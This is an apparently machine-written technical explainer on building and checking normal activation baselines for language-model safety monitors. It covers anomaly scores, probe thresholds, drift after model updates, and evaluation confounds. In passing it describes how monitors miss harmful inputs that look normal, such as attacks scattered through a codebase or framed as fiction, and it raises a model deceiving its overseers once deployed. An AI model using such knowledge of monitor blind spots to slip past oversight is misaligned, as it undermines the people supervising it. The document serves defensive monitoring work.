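# Establishing normal baselines for a language model's internal states across tasks, users and model updates

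## What a baseline of internal states is and why it moves

A baseline of a language model's internal states is a stored description of the numbers the model computes while it handles ordinary traffic. Safety teams build one for use with a monitor, a program that reads those numbers as the model runs and raises an alarm when they differ from the baseline by more than a set limit. The numbers that count as ordinary change as users bring new kinds of work and developers retrain or replace their models. Within a few months, a baseline can become so outdated that the monitor raises many false alarms or misses the cases it was built to catch.

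### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes an adjustment from the current token and the tokens before it, then adds the adjustment to the vector. For layer ℓ and token position j, the step is

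h(ℓ, j) = h(ℓ−1, j) + u(ℓ, j)

where h is the running sum and u is what the layer contributes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position for one input, and most monitors take their activations from the residual stream.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a 1,000-token prompt yields about 131 million activation values. Monitors use a small fraction of these. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses only the values from the final token of each prompt, at six depths between layer 4 and layer 24. The final token is a reasonable choice because the model can draw on the whole prompt when computing activations there.

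A model normally doesn't need these intermediate results after it has produced its text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as "used, then discarded". A monitor scores them before they are discarded, which takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the extra computation for its whole screening system at roughly 1%, including a second, more computationally demanding classifier for suspicious conversations.

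A model's activations can be read only by whoever hosts its weights, the stored numbers that define it. A company that rents a model over the internet only sends and receives text, so it can put a text filter around the model but depends on the provider for a baseline of internal states. Text filters also move easily from one model to another, whereas an activation monitor, as Duan points out, is specific to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights). Outside researchers face the same limit on access, so they can run controlled experiments only on models whose weights are public, which are mostly much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

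### A description of normal activations, or a range of normal scores

One way to build a baseline is to run a reference sample, meaning a set of inputs that count as normal, through the model and summarize the resulting activations, for instance by their average and spread. Each later input then gets an anomaly score, which measures how far its activations lie from that summary. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of what might go wrong. Its drawback is that any departure raises the score, including departures that nobody cares about.

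*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) shows how easily this happens. It uses models deliberately trained to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains the name Bob. The detector learned from Alice prompts alone and then had to flag faulty reasoning. In the original version of the test, every normal prompt contained the same name, so a detector could score well just by detecting that the name was not Alice. The researchers had to add more names to make the test fair.

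The other way starts from a probe: a small classifier, usually linear, that someone has trained on labelled activations to detect one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A linear probe multiplies the activation x by a set of learned weights w and adds a constant b, which gives a single score:

s = w·x + b

Here the baseline is the range of scores that benign traffic produces, and the operator sets the alarm threshold near the top of that range. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study the case where the operator sets the threshold once, so that it flags 1% of benign prompts, and then changes neither the probe nor the threshold.

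The same change affects a baseline of activations and a baseline of probe scores differently. Suppose every activation shifts by the same vector d. An anomaly score based on distance will usually change whatever the direction of d, but the score of a linear probe with weight vector w changes by w·d, which is zero if d is at right angles to w. A probe's scores can therefore stay the same through a large change unrelated to its target. For the same reason, a probe for cyberattacks offers little protection against a kind of harm that nobody thought to label.

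### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano (2022) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags unusual internal processing. His post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of recovering information that a model has computed but does not output.) The post opens with the example of an AI system that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The owner wants to know whether the system predicts a diamond on screen because the diamond will stay in place or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, but the predicted images are the same in both cases.

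Christiano suggested starting from a set of cases in which the diamond really did stay in place, finding the "normal reason" the model predicts a diamond in them, and then checking whether that reason still applies to each new prediction. More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over a trusted set D. A new input x* gives a deviation f(x*) − E[f]. The task is to determine how much of this deviation comes from the mechanisms that already make f vary within D, and how much comes from something new. Christiano hoped the same test might expose a model that answers honestly during training for strategic reasons and stops once it is in use.

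The difficulty is in defining "reason". In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and his collaborators wrote that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. In the meantime, they recommended experiments with a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. Such work commonly uses statistical distance as a stand-in for a difference in mechanism. This assumes that anomalous behavior shows up as a statistical outlier inside the network, which Johnston and colleagues openly state as a hypothesis. Nothing in the original proposal guarantees that it will.

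*Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper, reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to run both. Google has since put probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested a linear probe on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", in which a safeguard scores real conversations without intervening in them.

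In July 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers for two of the three models in its GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when a classifier detects a suspicious activation pattern, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The company trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the safeguards for the company's later Astra model build on the same system.

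### What makes a baseline move

Three things can change after someone has fitted a baseline: the inputs, the people who write them, and the model.

Inputs change when users bring the model different work. A team might fit its monitor on short questions, only for customers to start pasting in whole code repositories. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones, even though the model and what the probes were trained to detect stayed the same.

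A change of users is harder to isolate, because a new group can affect the model only through the text they write. Even so, small personal details can matter. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single name in their normal prompts with a wider set of names and tested the detector on new names, detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and on many tasks it became much worse. The names belonged to invented characters in simple quiz questions, so the result is only a rough guide to real users, who differ in far more than their names. Operators still have good reason to track users separately from tasks, because the false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic can be low even if one group of customers triggers most of the false alarms.

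The model changes when its developer fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples), compresses it, or replaces it with a new release. Duan trained probes on two open models, fine-tuned the models, and ran the original probes on the fine-tuned models' activations. Many of the probes became clearly less accurate. New probes trained on those activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. So the activations still contained the information, but the original probes' directions no longer matched it well.

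In live traffic these causes often occur together. A new release attracts new users, who try new things with it. To isolate the model's effect, an operator can run a stored set of prompts through both the old and new versions. Since the prompts are identical, any difference in the activations comes from the model. Shire and Kim designed their experiments this way. However, a fixed set of prompts can't detect changes in what users send.

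### Unusual and harmful are different things

An anomaly score measures how much an input differs from the reference sample. An input unlike the sample is called out-of-distribution, whether or not it is dangerous. For example, if a new programming language comes out and thousands of developers ask a model for help with it, their harmless prompts may well produce activations unlike any in the reference sample.

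The reverse case, a harmful input that looks normal, is more worrying. Anthropic describes attacks in which someone breaks a harmful request into pieces, scatters them as functions through a codebase, and then asks the model to put them together and answer. To a casual reader, this looks like an ordinary programming job, and the input may fall well inside the normal range. Kramár and colleagues note that cyberattacks are a difficult area in any case, since harmful requests closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend networks.

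A disguise in the text may not carry over to the activations, so whether it does has to be measured. Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output, which is one reason to read activations. Christiano's proposed method similarly looks for outliers in how the model handles an input. He observed that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input, or normally on a strange one. Connecting such anomalies to bad behavior was still a core problem when Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu about the approach. An alarm from an anomaly detector is therefore a reason to look more closely, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety.

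### How to read a monitor's scores

To illustrate the usual measures of a monitor, the table lists ten invented inputs, five benign and five harmful, with the score a monitor gives each one. The last column shows the scores after a model update that raises all of them by 4.

| Input | Harmful? | Score | Score after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a menu | No | 1 | 5 |
| Summarize a contract | No | 2 | 6 |
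| Fix a Python loop | No | 3 | 7 |
| Attack code scattered through a codebase | Yes | 4 | 8 |
| Attack instructions framed as fiction | Yes | 5 | 9 |
| Write a program in a new language | No | 6 | 10 |
| Write code that steals passwords | Yes | 7 | 11 |
| Test the user's own firewall | No | 8 | 12 |
| Write ransomware | Yes | 9 | 13 |
| Shut down a hospital's network | Yes | 10 | 14 |

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at any score of 7 or more. Before the update, it flags one of the five benign inputs, the firewall test. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm at a given threshold, is therefore 20%. It also flags three of the five harmful inputs, so its recall, the share of true cases caught, is 60%. Because lowering the threshold can raise recall, researchers often set the threshold to allow a fixed FPR and report the recall at that rate. This monitor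 has a recall of 60% at 20% FPR. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to rise to 9 and recall falls to 40%.

AUROC, which some papers call AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input (or, for an anomaly detector, a random anomalous one) scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly. The table contains 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign input. The harmful input scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80.

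AUROC can look reassuring while performance at low false-alarm rates gets worse. Across all the model updates Duan tested, both compression and fine-tuning, harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The loss of recall matters more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

In the last column, every input keeps its place in the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.80. Recall at 20% FPR is also still 60%, because that measure is calculated with the threshold moved to suit the new scores. But the monitor in service still uses a threshold of 7. It now flags three of the five benign inputs, a false-positive rate of 60%, and it catches all five harmful ones only because it flags nearly everything. Raising the threshold to 11 would restore the old rates.

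Real updates can come close enough to adding a constant to every score that they cause the same problem. Shire and Kim compared false-positive rates before and after updates in 18 test cases built from public models. In the worst case, the rate at the frozen threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to about 151,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. In seven cases the false-positive rate neither doubled nor halved, but an operator who checked only AUROC could not have told those seven from the other 11.

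## Recording activations and measuring distance from normal

To compute an anomaly score, an operator must choose which activations to record and which formula to apply to them. The recording choices come first because a baseline is valid only for the kind of activations it was computed from. For example, an average taken at layer 16 on the final prompt token can't serve as a reference for layer 20 or for response tokens.

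Researchers developed most of the formulas on image classifiers, whose internal vectors they call features. The same formulas apply unchanged to language models, but the gains may differ in size.

### Which layer

Middle layers are a sensible place to start recording, because early layers stay close to the wording of the text and the last layers are mainly used to predict the next token. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measured distance from normal at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When they scored each token separately, middle layers worked best except for Gemma on dialogue summaries and a multiple-choice exam, where the last layer did better. However, they were trying to detect wrong answers, and a different layer could be best for detecting misuse.

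Choosing the best layer by experiment requires examples of what the monitor should catch. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), selects eight layers using a set of jailbreaks. That set shares no prompts or attack templates with the test set, because a layer chosen on the test data would look better than it is.

Combining layers avoids relying on a single choice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a score M_ℓ at each layer ℓ and added the scores with weights α_ℓ:

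M(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

Combining scores from several layers improved detection in a test on an image classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall rose from 54.5% with one layer to 91.5% with the combination. A logistic regression on validation samples set the weight for each layer, and it gave unhelpful layers a weight near zero. An operator with no examples of anomalies can still add the scores with equal weights, but then the unhelpful layers contribute noise.

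The choice of layer may matter little when the departure from normal is obvious. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained an eight-layer model on simple stories and sorted clean stories from heavily misspelled ones at each layer. The stories classed as abnormal were largely the same for any two layers, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

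### Which tokens, and prompt or response

Recording activations only at the last prompt token gives one vector per input and keeps storage small. However, a short suspicious passage early in a long prompt may leave little trace in that vector.

Averaging the activations of all prompt tokens takes the whole prompt into account. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdaptiveGuard*, at the second-to-last layer of a small GPT-2 model they had trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. An average is less sensitive to any one token, but deviations in opposite directions cancel. If one token is 5 units above normal and another is 5 units below, their average is normal.

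The alternative is to score every token and then average the scores. In the same example, both tokens are 5 units away, so the average score is 5. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the two approaches by using the scores to decide which answers to reject. Distances computed from averaged activations were usually no better than rejecting answers at random. Scoring token by token did better on every dataset except the dialogue summaries. Their full method, which also combines layers, added 5 to 8% to the model's running time. A monitor could use the highest token score instead of the average, which would make a single odd passage stand out. However, long inputs would score higher by chance.

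*ALIEN* (2025), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty, tests a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Learning those weights requires labelled examples, so the method suits probes better than unsupervised baselines.

A monitor that reads prompt activations can intervene before the model writes anything. Response activations show what the model does with the request, and a monitor can score them as the text appears, as *TrajGuard* does. However, a baseline for responses needs a reference sample of responses, and someone has to decide which ones count as normal. When Vazhentsev and colleagues built the reference only from responses that had passed a quality check, their measure of success rose by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

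### Raw or normalized vectors

An operator can store each vector as it is or divide it by its length, so that only its direction remains:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖

Raw vectors keep any information that their length carries about whether an input is unfamiliar. Sun, Ming and colleagues observed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) that familiar images tended to produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. But Müller and Hein showed in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that this pattern doesn't hold for image models in general. If length varies for reasons unrelated to familiarity, scaling all vectors to the same length makes the remaining differences easier to detect, though how much this helps depends on the distance formula.

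### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the ordinary, or Euclidean, distance between an activation x and the average activation μ of the reference sample. It treats every direction alike, even though normal activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference sample. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which normal activations vary a lot.

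Suppose activations have only two coordinates, which vary independently with mean (0, 0) and variances of 100 and 1. The covariance matrix is Σ = diag(100, 1), and the standard deviations are 10 and 1.

| Activation | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | √(10²/100) = 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | √(5²/1) = 5 |

The point (0, 5) is five standard deviations from the mean, while (10, 0) is only one, which is common in normal traffic, even though (10, 0) is farther from the mean by Euclidean distance. Many papers leave out the square root and report the squared distance. This doesn't change how inputs rank, but a threshold set for one version won't work for the other.

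Lee and colleagues designed their score for classifiers, so they used a separate mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes. An input's score is its distance from the nearest class mean. General language-model traffic has no ready-made classes. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a single mean. Yang and colleagues used two, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flagged inputs far from both. A familiar kind of attack lies close to the unsafe mean, so it isn't flagged as an anomaly, and they relied on the classifier itself to block it.

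### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over independent directions:

d²(x) = Σ_i l_i² / λ_i

where l_i is how far x lies from the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of normal activations in that direction. With thousands of directions, the uninformative ones can drown out the rest. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this when they tried to separate two similar collections of photographs. The unfamiliar photographs stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions both collections had similar distances, but those directions still made up a large part of the total.

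Their remedy was to subtract a second squared distance, measured from a broad background distribution:

RMD_k(x) = d_k²(x) − d_0²(x)

Here d_k is the distance from class k, and d_0 is the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The final score is the smallest value over the classes. AUROC on the photographs rose from 0.750 to 0.811.

Ren and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model, on requests to a digital assistant, some of which were for services it didn't offer. AUROC was 0.755 with plain distance and 0.920 with relative distance. After they fine-tuned BERT on the in-scope requests, relative distance no longer had an advantage, scoring 0.976 against 0.979 for plain distance. Relative distance therefore seems most useful when the vectors carry a lot of information unrelated to the task, which is likely for general-purpose models.

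A baseline with only one class needs a separate background sample. If the distance to the baseline and the distance to the background are computed from the same data, they are identical, and the score, which is the difference between them, is always zero. Vazhentsev and colleagues took their background from a different dataset, and the subtraction usually improved their combined scores.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the background has the same mean but a variance of 100 in both directions. The point (30, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from both the reference sample and the background, so its relative score is 0. It deviates only in a direction where text in general varies just as much. For (0, 5), the relative score is 25 − 0.25 = 24.75, almost as high as its original score of 25.

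### Why vector length upsets the distance

Mahalanobis distance works best when normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Almost all vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have nearly the same length. With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the typical length is 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Müller and Hein found that vector lengths in many image models vary far more than this, both between classes and within them. In one widely used model, SwinV2-B, long vectors received high anomaly scores and short vectors low ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Unfamiliar images with short vectors therefore looked normal. Even a plain black image could receive a low score, because an image with so little variation often produces small activations.

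Their fix was to normalize every vector before estimating the means and the covariance, and to normalize each new input as well. They tested it on 44 image models with five sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed as normal fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Papers in this field often call this share the false-positive rate because they treat "normal" as the positive class. If "unfamiliar" is the positive class instead, average recall at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 57.5% to 65.1%.

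Normalization helped 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of fairly similar length, so there was little to correct. This suggests that normalization is worth trying on a language model if scores rise with vector length on normal inputs that weren't used to fit the baseline.

### Nearest neighbours and density models

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of normal activations. The operator stores the normalized reference vectors and measures the distance from a new vector to the k-th closest one:

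r_k(x̂) = ‖x̂ − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation and used values from 50 to 1,000, depending on the dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, k = 10 with a random 1% of the reference images worked about as well as k = 1,000 with all of them. Normalization was essential: without it, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as normal was 61 percentage points higher.

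Nearest-neighbour distance avoids inverting a covariance matrix but requires storing the reference vectors. Ten thousand vectors of width 4,096 contain about 41 million numbers, compared with 17 million in a full covariance matrix. The sample also needs at least k examples of each rare but legitimate kind of request. With fewer, the k-th neighbour of such a request will always be a different kind of request, and it will tend to score as abnormal.

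Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours worked better than Mahalanobis distance on their image models. Müller and Hein found the opposite across a larger set of models, where the nearest-neighbour score missed 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 34.9% for normalized Mahalanobis distance. Both studies used image models, so they don't establish which score suits a language model.

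Density models estimate how probable each activation is under normal traffic, p(x), and use −log p(x) as the anomaly score. With a single Gaussian this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the ranking of inputs is the same. A Gaussian mixture allows several clusters:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

where N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the share of traffic in cluster k. Suppose normal traffic consists of translation and programming, with well-separated activations. A point midway between the clusters may lie close to the overall mean and look normal to a single Gaussian, while a mixture can give it a low probability.

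*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) studies mixture models that always leave some probability for a cluster that hasn't appeared yet. The weight for assigning a new input x to existing cluster k is N_k p(x | D_k), where D_k is the data already in that cluster and N_k is its size. The weight for assigning x to a new cluster is α p(x), where α is a setting and p(x) is the density before any data from that cluster arrive. The paper proves that relative Mahalanobis distance closely approximates this calculation when the clusters are large, share one covariance, and are far apart relative to their width.

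Linderman and colleagues also found that the 1,000 classes in ImageNet do not share one covariance, which is a reason to fit each cluster separately. However, this requires many parameters, since a single covariance matrix of width 4,096 has 8.4 million distinct entries.

More flexible models haven't clearly improved results enough to justify that burden. On the paired photograph collections, Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a neural density model, which raised AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.761, while simple subtraction reached 0.810. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to add Gaussian mixtures to existing ImageNet-scale models had not succeeded. *SentryVLA* (2026), which monitors the internal states of a robot-control model, compared a single Gaussian with a mixture and with nearest neighbours and kept the single Gaussian. A single Gaussian is therefore a reasonable first choice,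 with nearest neighbours as a check on its assumptions.

### Scores from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" out of a large dictionary. These features are directions in the activation space, and many of them correspond to recognizable concepts. The network encodes the activation x as feature strengths z and then reconstructs it as x̃:

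z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̃ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many features are completely inactive for any given token. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature strength:

loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

Suresh and colleagues reasoned that an unfamiliar activation should need more features, reconstruct poorly, or both. They first tested this on a model with 25 million parameters, trained only on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features at layer 6 rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in three-quarters of the words in exam questions raised the count by about 10%.

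Jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama also activated more features at the final prompt token than those that failed, but classifying them by this count alone was correct only 68% of the time.

They also combined reconstruction error and surprising features into one "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log[(1 − p_i) / p_i]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and p_i is how often feature i is active there. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of log 99, about 4.6, while one active half the time has a weight of zero. Features active more than half the time lower the score.

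On stories with typos in 20% of the words, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so using both might catch more than either alone. With typos in 80% of the words, their correlation rose to 0.66 and both were nearly perfect. These comparisons come from the 25-million-parameter story model, and misspelling is a much simpler kind of abnormality than misuse.

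An operator also needs a suitable autoencoder for the model and layer. Some designs keep a fixed number of features active for every token, so the count can't serve as a warning. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only autoencoders trained with the penalty shown above, which lets the count vary.

### How many reference vectors a covariance needs

A covariance matrix estimated from too few vectors makes the reference sample look more typical than new traffic. Suppose normal activations are Gaussian with width D = 4,096 and the reference sample has n = 10,000 vectors. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the reference vectors from their own mean is 4,096. For fresh vectors from exactly the same distribution, the average is

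D(n + 1) / (n − D − 2) = 4,096 × 10,001 / 5,902 ≈ 6,940

The estimated covariance fits chance patterns in the reference sample, so it underestimates the variance in some directions. Dividing by those small variances inflates the distances of new vectors, even though the traffic has not changed.

| Reference vectors | Average squared distance, reference vectors | Average squared distance, fresh normal vectors |
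|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | about 22,700 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | about 6,940 |
| 20,000 | 4,096 | about 5,150 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | about 4,270 |

This can make an alarm threshold far too low. With 10,000 reference vectors, all of their own squared distances would typically fall below 4,500. An operator who set the threshold at 4,500 would flag nearly every normal input after launch. The threshold has to come from held-out data, meaning normal inputs not used to estimate the mean or covariance. Nearest-neighbour scores need held-out data too, because each stored vector's closest neighbour is itself.

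Recording every token produces large samples quickly, but tokens from the same conversation resemble one another. A sample of 10,000 tokens from 50 conversations therefore contains much less information than 10,000 tokens that each come from a different conversation. For the same reason, each conversation should go entirely into the reference sample or entirely into the held-out data.

The formula can't be computed when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. A sample of 1,000 vectors can vary in at most 999 directions around its mean, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions. Inverting the covariance matrix would mean dividing by these zeros, so the inverse doesn't exist.

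### Shrinkage and dimension reduction

Shrinkage repairs the estimate by mixing it with a simpler matrix. If S is the sample covariance, a common version is

Σ_shrunk = (1 − a) S + a v I

where v is the average variance across all coordinates, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and a is a number between 0 and 1. This raises small variances and lowers large ones. As long as a is above zero and the data vary at all, no direction is left with zero variance and the matrix can be inverted.

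*Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a detector for time series that gives the sample covariance a weight of 0.95. A second detector in the paper uses a "ridge", which adds the same small constant to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. An operator can choose the amount of shrinkage by trying several values and keeping the one that makes held-out normal vectors most probable.

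Shrinkage reduces sensitivity somewhat. In the two-coordinate example the average variance is 50.5, so with a = 0.05 the variances change from 100 and 1 to about 97.5 and 3.5. The distance of (10, 0) barely changes, but the distance of (0, 5) drops from 5 to about 2.7. The loss is greatest in directions where normal activations vary least, and where a small departure is therefore most unusual.

A more drastic simplification is to ignore the covariances between coordinates and estimate only each coordinate's variance, which reduces the covariance matrix's 8.4 million distinct entries to 4,096. Linderman and colleagues tried such a model because their full covariance matrices could still overfit, even after they shrank each cluster's matrix towards a shared one.

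Dimension reduction cuts the number of directions before the covariance is estimated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference sample varies most and keeps only the first m. With m = 100 directions fixed in advance and 10,000 reference vectors, the average squared distance is 100 on the reference vectors and about 101 on fresh ones, so the gap almost disappears. *TrajGuard* combines PCA with shrinkage.

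PCA works well if anomalies show up in the directions that vary most, as they did in Ren and colleagues' photographs, but it removes the evidence of anomalies that appear elsewhere. Keeping only the first coordinate in the two-coordinate example would turn (0, 5) into 0, the centre of normal traffic. An operator can guard against this by recording the length of the discarded part as a second anomaly score. For (0, 5) that length is 5, which is five times the normal standard deviation in that direction.

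## Checking that the distance score finds real anomalies

A distance score gives every input a number, but the anomalous inputs may not get the highest numbers. An operator can check this on a test set of inputs labeled normal or anomalous. The reference sample still contains only normal inputs, and the operator uses the labels only to measure how well the finished score ranks anomalous inputs above normal ones, usually by AUROC. The result can still be misleading if the two groups differ in some trivial way that the score picks up, or if there was a mistake in building the test that makes a useful score look bad.

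### Differences in length

Jailbreak prompts are often much longer than ordinary questions. Many statistics of a model's activations change with input length, so a score can separate the two groups by length alone.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured this effect on toxic chat messages (ToxicChat), jailbreaks (Jailbreak), hateful tweets (HateSpeech) and spam text messages (Spam), each with a normal counterpart. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. On average, the anomalous inputs were 3.3 times as long as the normal ones in Jailbreak and 2.3 times in Spam and ToxicChat. Saghir sorted the inputs into bins by token count, drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs from every bin that contained both, and recalculated the AUROC. Saghir adapted three of the scores below from other researchers' methods and devised the fourth, trajectory radius.

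| Score | What it measures | Jailbreak, before and after matching | Spam, before and after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | Spread of token activations and their drift between layers | 0.836, 0.455 | 0.919, 0.530 |
| CED-1C | Distance from normal, compared with that of similar normal texts | 0.839, 0.626 | 0.890, 0.828 |
| Input-TV | Change in distance from normal between layers | 0.300, 0.533 | 0.528, 0.805 |
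| Trajectory radius | How unusually the activations develop across layers | 0.765, 0.850 | 0.828, 0.848 |

Input-D²H had the best result on Spam before matching and the worst afterwards. Input-TV was close to chance on the full Spam dataset but reached 0.805 among messages of similar length, so matching can also reveal a useful score.

Matching discards inputs that have no counterpart of similar length. In the trajectory-radius test on Spam, it left only 30% of the messages, and the matched result applies only to lengths that spam and normal messages share.

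### Anomalies that score as more normal than normal inputs

Trajectory radius summarizes each input in nine numbers, such as how much the activations change direction between neighbouring layers. Saghir chose these nine from 21 candidates, using labelled development data. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of the nine numbers from their average over 200 to 250 normal inputs.

This score had an AUROC of 0.444 on length-matched HateSpeech inputs held back from development, so hateful tweets tended to score as more normal than harmless ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers. On ToxicChat, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.457 and the classifier 0.656. In both datasets, the nine numbers contained some information about the label, but the distance score tended to rank the inputs in the wrong order.

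The reversals are modest, and the 95% interval for the held-out ToxicChat result includes chance. But Saghir found reversals on two more datasets with a method fixed in advance. AUROC was 0.467 for toxic comments from the Civil Comments collection and 0.435 for ironic tweets, and both intervals lay entirely below chance (0.5). Distance to the ten nearest reference inputs did no better on the ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.415.

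The cause lies in how widely each group is spread. Let m be the average of a group of inputs, C the group's covariance matrix, μ the reference mean, and P the inverse of the reference covariance. For an input x in the group,

x − μ = (x − m) + (m − μ)

Substituting this into the squared Mahalanobis distance gives

d²(x) = (x − m)ᵀP(x − m) + 2(m − μ)ᵀP(x − m) + (m − μ)ᵀP(m − μ)

Over the whole group, x − m averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. The mean squared distance is therefore

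mean d² = (m − μ)ᵀP(m − μ) + tr(PC)

The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the reference mean. The second, the sum of the diagonal entries of PC, measures how widely the group's members scatter around that centre. A group with a distant centre can still have a small mean squared distance if its members lie close together.

For example, suppose each input has one coordinate. Five normal inputs have the values −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and five anomalous inputs have the values 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The reference mean is 0 and P is 1.

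| Group | Squared displacement of centre | Spread | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Anomalous | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Each anomalous input is farther from 0 than one normal input and closer to 0 than the other four, so the AUROC of the distance score is 5/25, or 0.20. A linear classifier could instead rank the inputs by the coordinate itself, which would give an AUROC of 15/25, or 0.60.

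The held-out HateSpeech data followed the same pattern. Hateful tweets had a displacement term 0.38 higher than normal tweets and a spread term 2.08 lower, so their mean squared distance was about 1.69 lower.

Saghir then moved the anomalous points away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. On Spam, where the anomalous group had the larger spread, equalizing the spread lowered AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. This adjustment requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, so it can explain a reversal but can't correct one during deployment.

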